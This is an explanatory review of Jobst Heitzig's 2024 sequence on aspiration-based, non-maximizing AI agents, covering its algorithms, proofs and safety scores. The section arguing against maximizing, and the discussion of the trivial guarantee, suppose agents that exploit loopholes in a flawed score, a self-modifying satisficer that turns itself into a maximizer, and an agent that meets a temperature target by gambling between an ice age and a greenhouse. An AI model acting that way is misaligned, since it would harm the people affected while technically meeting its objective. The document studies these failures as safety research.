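# Jobst Heitzig's "Aspiration-based designs" sequence: AI agents that meet a target instead of maximizing

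## What the sequence proposes and why

Theories of artificial agents mostly assume that an agent maximizes, meaning that it predicts how each available plan would affect a score its designers wrote down and carries out the plan with the highest expected score. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a sequence of five posts, describes agents that aim to meet a target instead. A group around the mathematician Jobst Heitzig published it in 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss AI safety. A user gives such an agent a target for some quantity, such as a number of apples or a range of temperatures, and the agent chooses its actions so that the quantity's expected value meets the target. The group calls this target an aspiration.

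Heitzig is a senior researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and leads its FutureLab on game theory and networks of interacting agents. The sequence comes out of SatisfIA, a project at that lab. Its members are volunteers from AI Safety Camp and SPAR, two programmes for part-time safety research, and interns from the French écoles normales supérieures. In spring 2024 about a dozen people were giving it a few hours a week. Four posts appeared on 28 April 2024 and an appendix on 15 July 2024:

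- *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, by Heitzig, Bob Jacobs, Simon Fischer and Simon Dima, gives the motivation and the working assumptions.
- *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, by Heitzig, Fischer and possibly others, contains the mathematics for a single exact target.
- *3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, by Heitzig alone, widens the target to a range and asks how the agent should choose among the many ways of meeting it.
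- *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, by Heitzig, Joss Oliver, Dima and a contributor who posts as thomasfinn, sketches extensions to several quantities at once and to tasks with subtasks.
- *[Aspiration-based designs] A. Damages from misaligned optimization*, by Heitzig and co-authors, models what goes wrong when an agent maximizes a flawed score.

### One task, four kinds of agent

The second post explains its vocabulary with the example of a household's AI butler, which shops for apples about once a week. The butler plans with a Markov decision process (MDP), which models a task as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A state might record the time, the butler's location, and how many apples it has. Taking the bus is an action, and the model includes some probability that the bus arrives after the market has closed. A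 policy sets the probability that the agent takes each action in each situation.

The evaluation metric is the quantity the task is about, here the number of apples the household and the butler have between them. Each step changes the metric by an amount called the Delta, which is plus six when a merchant hands over six apples and minus one when the butler drops one. The Deltas of the whole trip add up to the Total. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the corresponding terms are reward and return, but the sequence does not assume that more of the metric is better. For example, the metric could be global mean temperature or a client's body mass.

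The household eats 21 apples a week on average and likes to keep five in reserve, so it sets the target at 21 + (5 − x), where x is the current stock. With five apples left, the butler should bring 21, and with two left, it should bring 24.

A maximizer looks for the policy with the highest expected Total. If the task mentions only apples, it buys every apple it can reach. (Heitzig's team counts an agent as a maximizer only if its algorithm receives a function and searches for that function's maximum. Without this condition every agent would be one, because for any behaviour one can find some function, after the fact, that the behaviour maximizes.)

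A satisficer (the term goes back to the economist Herbert Simon) accepts any policy with an expected Total of at least 21. The trouble is that buying up the whole market also passes this test. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that a satisficer able to modify itself can very easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer.

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, starts from a base distribution of plans, such as the shopping trips people ordinarily make. It ranks the plans by expected apples and picks one at random from the top fraction. If one ordinary trip in a thousand empties the market and the agent draws from the top tenth, it will empty the market one time in a hundred. This limits extreme behaviour, but the quantilizer still ranks plans higher for yielding more apples, and the size of the risk depends on the base distribution.

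The aspiring agent must make the expected Total equal 21, so an average of either two or 40 apples would be a failure. Because the requirement concerns only the average, a butler that tossed a coin to choose between no apples and 42 would satisfy it. If the errand is weekly and the apples keep, the household can tolerate some variation, since the deviations tend to even out. It would still prefer less variation, which the sequence treats as a separate criterion.

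### The case against maximizing

The team has far more powerful systems in mind than one that buys apples. SatisfIA gives the example of an AI that manages the climate. Its task should be to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP, rather than to maximize some complicated function of temperature and GDP.

The *Informal introduction* starts from two concerns. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be inevitable, which the team assumes without argument, and it may be impossible to implement an objective function that is safe to maximize. The team gives four reasons for the second concern. There may be no moral truths that everyone could accept, in which case there would be nothing for a universal objective function to express. Humanity has struggled over values throughout recorded history, so people are unlikely to agree in time. Even if they did, someone would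 have to turn their agreement into a formula that a machine can compute. And a formula detailed enough to capture what they agreed on might be too complicated for anyone to verify that the machine follows it.

These reasons make it likely that any function people write down will be wrong somewhere, but they don't yet show that maximizing a slightly wrong function does much harm. The fourth reason also applies to targets, since an agent can fail to follow an aspiration as easily as a score.

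Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, fills the gap. An agent that maximizes a score tends to find loopholes and sacrifice whatever the score leaves out. Taken literally, the law also applies to aspirations, because they are targets. The argument therefore has to be about how hard the agent optimizes. The worst damage should come from the last stretch of optimization, where the agent gives up a great deal for a slightly higher score. *Damages from misaligned optimization* looks for this effect in two toy models.

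In the first, an agent spends a household's fixed budget on several goods. The household's true utility is the sum of c · log(x) over all goods, where x is the amount bought and c is how much the household values that good. Utility is highest when spending is proportional to the c values, but the agent has only estimates of them and spends in proportion to those. In the appendix's two-good illustration, the true values are 3 and 6 and the estimates are 0.2 and 1.2. The agent should spend a third of the budget on the first good but spends a seventh, losing about 1.03 units of utility. If its estimate for a valued good shrinks toward zero, the loss grows without limit. This is the familiar worry about leaving a value out of an agent's objective, although here the result follows from the logarithm, which gives a household with none of a good it values a utility of minus infinity.

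The team then drew many sets of true values and estimates at random, ranked a large sample of random budget splits by the estimates, and computed the average true utility at each rank. A parameter σ sets the size of the errors. At σ = 1, an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides a value by about 2.7. In this case, average true utility rises throughout the ranking, from about −50 at rank 200 to about −37 at the top, so maximizing estimated utility works better than stopping short of the maximum. At σ = 3, the factor is about 20, and average true utility rises until about rank 950 but falls sharply over the top fifty ranks. An agent that always took the split at the 95th percentile would do better than one that always took the top-ranked split.

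In this model, the effect appears only when the estimates are very bad and the agent takes them at face value. The team thinks an agent that knew how large its errors tend to be, and corrected for them, would not show the effect. Judging by the numbers, the remedy is to stop somewhat below the top, which is closer to quantilizing than to aiming at a fixed value.

The second model is about learning what people want from a ranking, much as developers train chatbots on human preferences. A person cares about five quantities and ranks 20 example states of the world, with small errors. The agent fits a polynomial utility function to the ranking and picks the state it scores highest among 1,000 new ones. In 100 simulations, its pick was among the truly worst 200 states about a quarter of the time. The team calls this worse than random, since a random pick would be there a fifth of the time, but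 with 100 runs a gap of five percentage points could be due to chance. The pick was also among the true top 100 in about a quarter of runs, compared with a tenth for a random pick. A fairer reading is that the maximizer finds an excellent state more often than a random pick would, and a terrible one at least about as often. The poor fit is not surprising, because a polynomial of this kind has 1,024 coefficients and the agent sees only 20 examples.

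### What the team assumes

The designs rest on six working hypotheses. Heitzig's team asks readers to assume these and see what follows, even if they don't believe them. The team describes its work as exploratory, with no clear conclusions so far.

The sequence's primary hypothesis is that no one should let an AGI maximize any function of the state of the world or of how the world changes over time, even a carefully written utility function. Some optimization is still allowed. For example, the agent might maximize the entropy of its own policy (roughly, how random its choices are) within limits, because entropy is a property of the policy and not of the world. The team acknowledges that an agent that never maximizes could still cause another agent to do so, but leaves this problem outside the project.

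The next premise is that programmers must write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the world model, which the agent may learn. That way people know the algorithm in advance and can prove that it has certain properties. This is also the most restrictive premise on the list, because it excludes any single neural network that both holds the knowledge and picks the actions. The language models that companies now run as agents are largely of that kind.

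The team also wants to study planning before learning. It assumes that the agent already has a fixed, good enough probabilistic model of the world and asks only how the agent should decide. This simplifies the mathematics, but the guarantees hold only if the model predicts correctly.

Two further premises are more like hopes. One is that some useful safety criteria, such as how much an action changes the agent's surroundings, don't refer to particular human values. If so, designers could make an agent safer without first settling what people value. The other is that designers can and should guarantee some aspects of an agent's performance and behaviour. The second post proves one such guarantee, for exact targets.

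The last premise concerns computing time. With three actions in each state, ten states allow 59,049 deterministic policies and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Methods that must search a large share of them, such as naive quantilization over complete policies, soon become infeasible. The team instead relies on Bellman-style recursion, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

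### From learning to planning

The project began with reinforcement learning rather than planning. In 2023, during an internship under Heitzig, Clément Dumas, then a final-year bachelor's student, tried to make agents learn to meet targets. Dumas describes this work in *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, and the results appeared that October in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*. Q-learning is a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error to estimate the total reward that will follow each action in each state. An ordinary agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

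Dumas first had the agent aim for a fixed position between the lowest and highest estimates, rather than for the highest. At 0 the agent minimizes, at 1 it maximizes, and at 0.5 it aims halfway, mixing two actions if necessary. In bandit problems, which are repeated choices among options like slot machines, the return rose linearly with this setting, so a user could work out which setting gives which return. In a simple boat-racing game, the curve looked quadratic, and users had no reliable way to predict the return from the setting. An agent set below 1 might still come very close to maximizing.

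The alternative was to give the agent the target itself and update it as rewards came in. The obvious rule is to subtract each reward from the target, but this can leave the agent with a target it cannot reach. An agent that aims for 10 and happens to receive 15 must then lose 5, which may be impossible. Dumas and Heitzig therefore tried *aspiration rescaling*. The agent works out where its target lies between a low and a high estimate of what it can still get, then sets its new target at the same relative position in the range available after the next step. Dumas proved that this keeps the target consistent from step to step, but plain subtraction was more stable in training.

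Dumas traces the difficulty to the estimates. Ordinary Q-learning works as long as the best action has the highest estimate, even if all the estimates are wrong. Rescaling needs accurate estimates, and early in training they were too low. In the bandit runs, the agent began each episode with maximizing actions, overshot its target, and later learned to compensate by avoiding reward toward the end of the episode. A variant that learned the upper and lower bounds separately matched plain subtraction in the bandits and the boat race after a million training steps, but it still did poorly in an empty grid where the agent had to reach an exit.

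Heitzig and Dumas came to attribute these problems more to the learning algorithms than to aspirations. After discussions with other safety researchers and comments from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Heitzig switched to planning and adapted the algorithms of agentmodels.org, an online textbook, to work with targets. The team reports that this worked much better. A planner computes the highest and lowest achievable Totals directly from its world model, so when the model is right, rescaling uses accurate numbers, which Dumas's agents lacked.

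## How the agent hits an exact expected value

Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, starts with the narrowest kind of goal, an expected Total that equals a single number. A goal about probabilities can take the same form. If reaching an acceptable final state adds one to the metric and nothing else changes it, the expected Total is the probability of ending in an acceptable state, and a user could set the target to 0.9.

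The agent's world model has finitely many states, and each state includes the time, so the agent never returns to a state it has left. It can therefore calculate backwards from the end of the task.

### What the agent can achieve

Before acting, the agent works out the highest and lowest averages it could bring about. Write V⁺(s) for the highest expected future Total from state s, and Q⁺(s, a) for the highest after taking action a there. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and δ(s, a, s′) is the expected Delta on the way. The Bellman equations connect these quantities:

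Q⁺(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (δ(s, a, s′) + V⁺(s′)), summed over all possible next states s′

V⁺(s) = the largest Q⁺(s, a) over all actions a

V⁺ is zero in every final state, because nothing more can change once the task is over. The agent then computes V⁺ for earlier states, working back one step at a time to the start. The same equations give the lowest values, V⁻ and Q⁻, with "smallest" in place of "largest". The feasibility interval of a state runs from V⁻(s) to V⁺(s), and that of an action from Q⁻(s, a) to Q⁺(s, a).

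In the post's worked example, the butler starts at home and can walk, take public transport, or stay there. If it walks, it certainly reaches the market. If it takes public transport, it arrives in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise comes home with nothing. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples, and then the task ends.

The calculation runs backwards from the market, whose interval is [3, 6]. Walking always leads there, so its interval is also [3, 6]. The interval for public transport is two thirds of that, [2, 4], and the interval for staying home is [0, 0]. The starting state's interval runs from the lowest of these numbers to the highest, [0, 6].

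### The coin toss that meets any feasible target

No policy can average more than V⁺ or less than V⁻ from the start, so the agent can only meet targets in the interval from V⁻ to V⁺. It can meet any target in that interval by choosing at random between two policies. The agent first computes how far up the interval the target lies, as a fraction p. It then follows the maximizing policy for the whole task with probability p, and the minimizing policy otherwise. For a target of 2.5 apples, p is 2.5/6, or 5/12, so the butler brings home six apples with probability 5/12 and none with probability 7/12.

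Heitzig's team calls this the trivial guarantee and says using it "would be catastrophic for safety". Suppose people ask an agent to restore the pre-industrial climate and measure success by global mean temperature. The agent could make the expected temperature exactly right by randomizing, with the right odds, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

The team also considers tossing a biased coin at every step to choose between the action with the highest Q⁺ and the one with the lowest Q⁻. Some bias must give the right average, because the average moves continuously from V⁻ to V⁺ as the bias goes from 0 to 1. For the butler, solving a quadratic equation gives a bias of about 0.54, but the team sees no practical way to find the bias in general. The agent would also take an extreme action at every step, and its behaviour would probably fluctuate more than if it tossed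 the coin once.

### Algorithm 1

The team's own method looks for moderate actions instead. The agent carries a target with it and revises the target as it goes. E(s) is its state-aspiration, the expected future Total it aims for on reaching state s. E(s, a) is its action-aspiration, the expected future Total it would aim for after choosing action a. In each state, the agent goes through six steps:

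1. For every action a, it sets E(s, a) to the value in the action's interval that is closest to E(s). If E(s) lies between Q⁻(s, a) and Q⁺(s, a), the target stays as it is. If not, the agent clips it to the nearer end.
2. It picks two candidate actions, a⁻ and a⁺, such that E(s, a⁻) ≤ E(s) ≤ E(s, a⁺).
3. It computes p = (E(s) − E(s, a⁻)) / (E(s, a⁺) − E(s, a⁻)). If both candidates have the same action-aspiration, this is 0/0, and the agent uses p = 1/2, though any probability would do.
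4. It selects a⁺ with probability p and a⁻ otherwise.
5. It carries out the selected action a and observes the next state s′.
6. It computes λ = (E(s, a) − Q⁻(s, a)) / (Q⁺(s, a) − Q⁻(s, a)), the relative position of its target in the action's interval. Its new target has the same relative position in the interval of the new state: E(s′) = V⁻(s′) + λ · (V⁺(s′) − V⁻(s′)).

Suitable candidates for step 2 always exist, because the action that attains V⁺(s) has an action-aspiration at or above E(s) and the action that attains V⁻(s) has one at or below it. The third post covers how to choose among the eligible actions.

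The last step is the aspiration rescaling that Heitzig and Dumas had tried in reinforcement learning. Because the agent carries its target from step to step, it can behave differently in the same state. A butler that reaches the market aiming for three apples buys one pack, while one aiming for 5.25 usually buys two.

The method also takes little computation. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends it to several metrics and shows that the computing time grows only linearly with the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state, of which the shopping trip has six.

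### Shopping for 2.5 apples

With a target of 2.5, the butler's action-aspirations are 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transport and 0 for staying home. Only the interval for public transport contains the target, so for the other two actions the butler uses the closest value in each interval.

Suppose the butler picks staying home and walking to the market as its candidates. It then walks with probability p = (2.5 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 5/6. If it walks, it arrives with a target of 3 and buys one pack. Otherwise it stays home. The expected value is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

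If public transport is one of the candidates, the butler always takes it, because that option's action-aspiration already equals the target. The target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way along the interval [2, 4], so λ = 1/4. If the butler reaches the market, its new target is 3 + 1/4 × 3 = 3.75, and it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. If it misses the market, its new target is 0, the only value still possible.

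The target rises from 2.5 to 3.75 because successful trips have to make up for failed ones (2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5). If the butler only subtracted the apples received so far from the target, the target would still be 2.5 at the market, because the ride brings no apples. The butler would then buy the minimum of three and average only two over all trips.

The Decision Transformer, a neural network that developers prompt with a desired return, subtracts each reward it receives from its target (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, gives two conditions that an update rule must meet. The new target must be feasible, and the rewards received plus the new targets must average out to the old target. Subtraction always meets the second condition but can violate the first. In Dumas's example, an agent that aims for 10 is equally likely to receive 15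 or 1. If it receives 1, it then collects the missing 9, but if it receives 15, it can't reach its new target of −5, so it averages 12.5.

The following table compares three ways for the butler to average 2.5 apples. The variances do not appear in the post but follow from the probabilities.

| Method | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss between maximizing and minimizing | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 8.75 |
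| Public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 4.25 |
| Walking or staying home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.25 |

A variance of 1.25 is the lowest possible here, since apples come in threes and the butler can never bring home exactly 2.5. Algorithm 1 allows both of the last two rows, and none of its six steps favours the better one. But an agent could tell them apart in advance by computing the variance with a recursion from Dima and colleagues, which resembles the Bellman equations.

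The intervals for walking and public transport both contain the target of 3.5. If the butler picks these two as candidates, it tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If it walks, it is still aiming for 3.5 when it arrives at the market, but if it takes public transport and gets there, it then aims for 5.25.

### Why the average comes out right

The post's main theorem is that the expected Total under Algorithm 1 exactly equals the initial target if the world model predicts the transitions correctly and the initial target lies in the feasibility interval of the initial state.

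The first part of the proof is that the agent never has an impossible target. Step 1 always puts the action-aspiration inside the action's interval. λ is therefore between 0 and 1, so step 6 puts the new state-aspiration inside the new state's interval.

The rest is an induction that runs backwards from the end of the task. In a final state, the target and the future Total are both zero. Now take any earlier state s, and assume that the agent meets its target on average from every state that can come next. After choosing action a, its expected future Total is then

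Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (δ(s, a, s′) + E(s′)).

Step 6 gives a formula for E(s′). Since λ is the same for every possible next state, it can move outside the sum, which splits into two parts:

(1 − λ) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (δ(s, a, s′) + V⁻(s′)) + λ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (δ(s, a, s′) + V⁺(s′)).

By the Bellman equations, the first sum is Q⁻(s, a) and the second is Q⁺(s, a). The expression therefore lies a fraction λ of the way from Q⁻(s, a) to Q⁺(s, a). Step 6 defined λ to make this value equal E(s, a), so the agent meets its action-aspiration on average.

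In state s, the agent chooses a⁺ with probability p and a⁻ with probability 1 − p, so its expected future Total from s is (1 − p) · E(s, a⁻) + p · E(s, a⁺). The agent chose p in step 3 to make this equal to E(s), which completes the induction.

Both halves rely on expected values being linear, meaning that the expected value of a mixture is the same mixture of the expected values. Medians and variances lack this property, so an agent could not steer toward a target median in the same way. The formulas for updating the target don't include the Delta the agent actually received, because the expected Delta is already part of Q⁻ and Q⁺ but not of V⁻ and V⁺. Moving from the Q interval to the V interval therefore removes it.

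Rescaling keeps the average right but does not correct for luck, even where the agent easily could. The post does not discuss this side effect. Suppose a merchant hands over either five or seven apples with equal probability, and the butler can then get any number from zero to ten elsewhere. The interval of possible expected totals is [6, 16]. A target of 11 lies in the middle, so the butler aims for five more apples in either case and ends up with 10 or 12. If it had instead subtracted the apples it received from the target, it would have got six or four more, and had 11 every time. In a task without chance events, the two rules give the same targets.

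### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem concerns only the average result, which is enough for a weekly errand because deviations even out over time. A project member notes in the comments under *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* that this requires bounded results and sufficiently independent chance events. A correct average is much less reassuring for a task that happens once, such as managing the climate. The coin toss between an ice age and a greenhouse would satisfy the theorem just as well as Algorithm 1 does, so any safety advantage has to come from the choice of actions.

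The guarantee also fails if the world model is wrong. Suppose public transport reaches the market in time with probability one half, but the model uses two thirds. A butler that takes it will aim for 3.75 apples on arrival and average 1.875 instead of 2.5. With the correct probability, the interval for public transport would have been [1.5, 3], and the butler would have aimed for five apples at the market to average 2.5. The damage from a model error depends on which candidates the agent happens to pick, because the mix of walking and staying home is unaffected by this probability and still averages 2.5.

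Clipping can cause a different problem by committing the agent to minimizing or maximizing for the rest of the task. When the agent clips a target to the lower end of an action's interval and then takes that action, λ is 0, and the new target is the lowest value achievable from the next state. The agent can only average that value by minimizing at every remaining step. Likewise, clipping to the upper end commits it to maximizing. This is harmless for the butler, since minimizing at the market means buying one pack. But if the metric were global temperature, the agent would minimize it for the rest of the task, which is just what the team wants to avoid.

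The team also considered rescaling in step 1, so that the target would have the same relative position in each action's interval as it has in the state's. This keeps the agent away from the ends of the intervals but makes the results more variable. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days, and its target is one apple in total. The interval at the start is [0, 2]. It becomes [0, 1] if the agent buys nothing on the first day and [1, 2] if it buys an apple. The target is in the middle of [0, 2], so rescaling gives action-aspirations of 0.5 and 1.5, and the agent tosses a coin to choose between the actions. On the second day its remaining target is 0.5 whatever it did before, so it tosses a coin again. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

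With clipping, both action-aspirations are 1, so the agent always ends up with exactly one apple, bought on one day or the other. The team chose clipping for this reason. Rescaling also increases the variance in the butler's trip. If the agent rescales in step 1 and mixes walking with staying home, the variance rises from 1.25 to about 5.7.

Another difficulty is that the agent must first solve the maximizer's problem. Once it has computed Q⁺, it could maximize by taking the action with the highest Q⁺ in every state, and it does so if the user sets the target at the top of the interval. When the target is moderate, Algorithm 1 keeps the agent from following this maximizing plan, even though the agent has already computed it.

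The post suggests building the intervals from two reference policies that are more moderate. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* had already described such policies as "safety bounds". For the butler, the lower policy could be to stay at home and the upper one to walk, with both buying a single pack if they reach the market. The interval at home would shrink to [0, 3] and the one at the market to the single value 3. The butler could still average 2.5 apples and would never buy six, but it could not meet a target of 3.5. Dima and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds after such a change as long as the target lies within the range that the reference policies span. Someone still has to find suitable policies. For tasks with several metrics, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* returns to maximization, using policies that each maximize a different weighted sum of the metrics.

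## Widening the target and choosing safer actions

A household that wants 21 apples a week would hardly notice if its butler averaged 20.5 or 21.5. In the sequence's third post, Heitzig therefore lets the user give the target as an interval and requires only that the expected Total lie inside it.

His argument for this is geometric. Suppose the butler walks to the market with probability x and otherwise stays home. At the market, it buys two packs of three apples with probability y and otherwise one pack. Each policy is then a point in a square, and its expected Total is x · (3 + 3y). Only the corner where x and y are both 1 maximizes this. The policies that average exactly 2.5 apples form a curve, which has no area, or "measure zero" in the term that also covers higher dimensions. The policies that average between two and three apples fill a band with positive measure, about 23% of the square.

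Heitzig infers that policies that hit a value exactly are "special" and potentially dangerous. This argument is weak by itself, because a policy that averages 2.5 apples can be almost identical to one that averages 2.501. Although the interval from 2.499 to 2.501 has positive measure, it gives the agent almost no extra freedom. The benefit of widening the target depends on how wide the interval is and how the agent uses that freedom.

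An even looser option would drop the requirement and only make policies less likely the further they are from the target. Heitzig compares this to how statisticians accept a biased estimator because its error is small. He keeps the interval for tasks where the user wants a guarantee.

### Algorithm 2

Algorithm 2 has the same six-step structure as the procedure for exact targets, but the state-aspiration E(s) and the action-aspirations E(s, a) are now intervals, and four of the steps change. Here m stands for the midpoint of an interval.

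- In step 1, the agent gives each action the interval closest to E(s) that fits inside the action's feasibility interval. This action-aspiration is as wide as E(s), or as wide as the action's feasibility interval if that is narrower.
- In step 2, it picks candidate actions a⁻ and a⁺ such that m(E(s, a⁻)) ≤ m(E(s)) ≤ m(E(s, a⁺)).
- In step 3, it computes p = (m(E(s)) − m(E(s, a⁻))) / (m(E(s, a⁺)) − m(E(s, a⁻))). The post prints a⁻ in place of a⁺ here, evidently by mistake, since the denominator would then always be zero.
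- In step 6, it rescales both ends of the action-aspiration to the next state's feasibility interval.

Step 1 never makes an action-aspiration wider than the state-aspiration, and the guarantee depends on this. Mixing two intervals with probabilities 1 − p and p gives an interval whose midpoint and width are weighted averages of the originals, with those probabilities as weights. Step 3 puts the new midpoint at the midpoint of E(s). Since neither of the two intervals is wider than E(s), the mixture isn't either, so it fits inside E(s). The rest of the proof is the same backward induction as before, so with a correct world model and a feasible target interval, the expected Total lies in that interval.

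Suppose the butler's target is [2, 3] and its candidates are staying home and walking. Staying home yields zero apples, and the closest interval for walking is [3, 4]. The midpoints are 0 and 3.5, so the butler walks with probability 2.5/3.5, or 5/7, to match the target's midpoint of 2.5. Mixing the two options this way gives an interval from about 2.14 to 2.86, which is inside the target. At the market the butler aims for [3, 4] and buys the second pack with probability 1/6. It averages 3.5 apples when it walks and 2.5 overall.

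That is exactly the midpoint of the target. The post does not mention it, but Algorithm 2 always achieves the midpoint on average, because steps 3 and 6 treat midpoints just as Algorithm 1 treats exact values. The wider goal allows many more policies, but the algorithm still produces only those that average exactly the midpoint.

The target's width does affect how the agent meets it. With an exact target of 2.5, a butler that walks aims for three apples, the lowest value that walking allows, and must minimize from then on. With the target [2, 3], it aims for an average of 3.5, and both purchases remain possible. A wide target therefore moves the agent away from the ends of the feasibility intervals, which eases the clipping problem of Algorithm 1. But it also increases the variance, from 1.25 to about 3.4 in this example.

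A user can ask for at least a certain amount, as with a satisficer, by setting the upper end of the target to the highest achievable value. Asked for at least 2.5 apples, the butler has the target [2.5, 6] and averages 4.25, whereas a satisficer could buy six every time. A goal about probabilities can likewise set a minimum instead of an exact value.

### Three scores for candidate actions

Both algorithms allow many choices of candidate actions, and Heitzig wants to use this freedom to choose safer ones. The third post tries out three scores that an agent can compute from numbers it already has. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

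- The *squared deviation of aspiration* is (E(s, a) − E(s))² / (V⁺(s) − V⁻(s))². It is low when choosing the action barely changes the target. This score concerns performance, since small changes should keep the variance of the Total low.
- The *squared extremity of aspiration* is 4 · (λ − 1/2)², with λ as in Algorithm 1. It is 0 when the action-aspiration lies in the middle of the action's feasibility interval and 1 at either end. Heitzig offers it as a simple safety criterion, in the hope that an agent whose targets stay near the middle will also act moderately.
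- The *squared extremity of Delta* uses the same formula, but λ is now the position of the action's expected Delta between the lowest and highest expected Deltas available in that state. It measures how extreme the immediate step is.

The deviation score is misleading in the butler's shopping trip. With a target of exactly 2.5 apples, public transport has a deviation of zero, yet its results vary more than those of choosing randomly between walking and staying home. This is because the score includes variation from the agent's own coin toss but not from a late bus.

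### Fourteen apples in seven days

Heitzig tests the two extremity scores on a task without chance events. An agent has seven days to end up with 14 apples, and each day it can harvest or eat up to six. Harvesting two a day would meet this target. The agent can still reach 14 after any action on the first day, so the deviation score is zero for every action and doesn't help it choose.

An agent that minimizes the extremity of aspiration harvests six apples on the first day. After harvesting a apples, it can still change its stock by up to 36 in either direction, so the action's feasibility interval is centered on a. The score is lowest when a is as close as possible to 14, and a can be at most six. By the same reasoning, the agent harvests six apples on the second day and two on the third, then lies in the grass.

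An agent that minimizes the extremity of Delta does the reverse. Doing nothing is the most moderate step, so it idles for four days. On the fifth day it must harvest two apples to keep the target within reach, and then six on each of the last two days.

| Score the agent minimizes | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremity of aspiration | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
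| Extremity of Delta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum, as the post computes it | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | one more apple | on one of | these days |
| Sum, with the scores as defined | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 or 5 | 5 or 4 |

Heitzig then adds the two scores and reports that the agent still begins with six apples, followed by four, two and one. This calculation adds the raw squares, which gives (14 − 6)² + 6² = 100 for six apples and 106 for five. The definitions, however, divide each square by the square of a range. On the first day, the range is 36 for the aspiration and 6 for the Delta. With these divisions, harvesting nothing has the lowest sum on the first day, and the agent leaves nine apples for the last two days. It never takes the most extreme action, so the sum does somewhat better than the post suggests, but the schedule is still far from two apples a day.

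Heitzig attributes the failures to the scores being calculated only one step ahead. The agent can lower the extremity of aspiration by getting the work done today, however hard it has to work, and it can lower the extremity of Delta by resting today, however hard it will have to work later. Adding the two scores only balances these errors, and the balance depends on the scale of each score.

### Why the agent should not minimize its scores

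Even with better scores, the team advises against always choosing the lowest-scoring action. Late in a task, few actions may keep the target unchanged, so an agent that insists on zero deviation might be unable to choose among actions on safety grounds. Many project members also believe that randomness makes an agent safer, an intuition that underlies quantilizers. Dima and colleagues argue that an action chosen at random from the adequate ones is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This holds only if few adequate actions are harmful.

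The proposed compromise is a softmin policy, in which the agent draws a⁻ and a⁺ independently from the eligible actions with probabilities proportional to exp(−β · score). At β = 0 all eligible actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the choice approaches strict minimization of the score. Designers unsure how large to make β can fix the odds between the most and least likely actions and compute β from those.

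Suppose designers set these odds at ten to one in the harvest and use the extremity of aspiration. On the first day, the agent then harvests six apples with a probability of about 17%, whereas strict minimization would make it certain to do so. It also eats apples about one time in five, although its task is to collect them. The guarantee holds whichever action the agent takes, since it can make up the difference later, but this behavior is odd for a method meant to make the agent careful.

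Designers who use several scores must also decide how far a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Suppose lower scores are better, and one action scores 0 and 0.8 on two criteria while another scores 0.45 on both. An agent that minimizes the sum would choose the first action, and one that minimizes the maximum would choose the second. Heitzig suggests using the CES function from economics, which has a parameter that moves gradually between these two rules. Alternatively, the agent could discard every action outside the best tenth of the range on one criterion, repeat this with the next, and use a softmin policy for the last. He warns that any such combination may omit some aspect of safety, and that an agent that strictly minimized it would again be optimizing a misspecified objective.

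### Disordering potential

The third post ends its discussion of the harvest by proposing scores that take the rest of the task into account. The most developed is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. It is meant to keep the agent out of situations where a malfunction or bad intention could throw its surroundings into disorder. Dima and colleagues relate it loosely to power seeking.

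The measure of unpredictability is Shannon entropy, which is zero when only one course of events is possible and grows as more become possible and equally likely. Write H(s) for the disordering potential of a state and H(s, a) for that of an action. Both follow from a recursion like the Bellman equations:

H(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (−log P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)), summed over all possible next states s′

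H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a)), summed over all actions a

H is zero in final states. The second equation gives the entropy under the most disordering policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(H(s, a)).

At the market, the butler can choose between two purchases whose results are certain, so H is log 2, or about 0.69. Walking always leads to the market and has the same value. Public transport adds uncertainty about arriving, which raises its value to log 3, or about 1.10. Staying home has a value of zero. A butler that used this score would favour walking over public transport, which also helps reduce the variance in this example.

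Disordering potential does not fix the harvest, however. Whatever the agent does on a given day, it has the same 13 options on every later day, so all its actions have the same disordering potential. The post's other farsighted proposal is the expected distance between the final state and the initial one. It doesn't help either if the state records only the day and the stock, since every schedule that ends with 14 apples leads to the same final state. A sum of squared daily changes over the whole week would distinguish the schedules, since it is 28 for two apples a day and 76 for either schedule with two days of six.

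Disordering potential also counts every kind of unpredictability, whether or not it is harmful. After an irreversible disaster, few further changes may be possible, so the disordering potential would be low. To compute it, the agent must work out the most disruptive policy available, much as Algorithm 1 must work out the maximizing policy.

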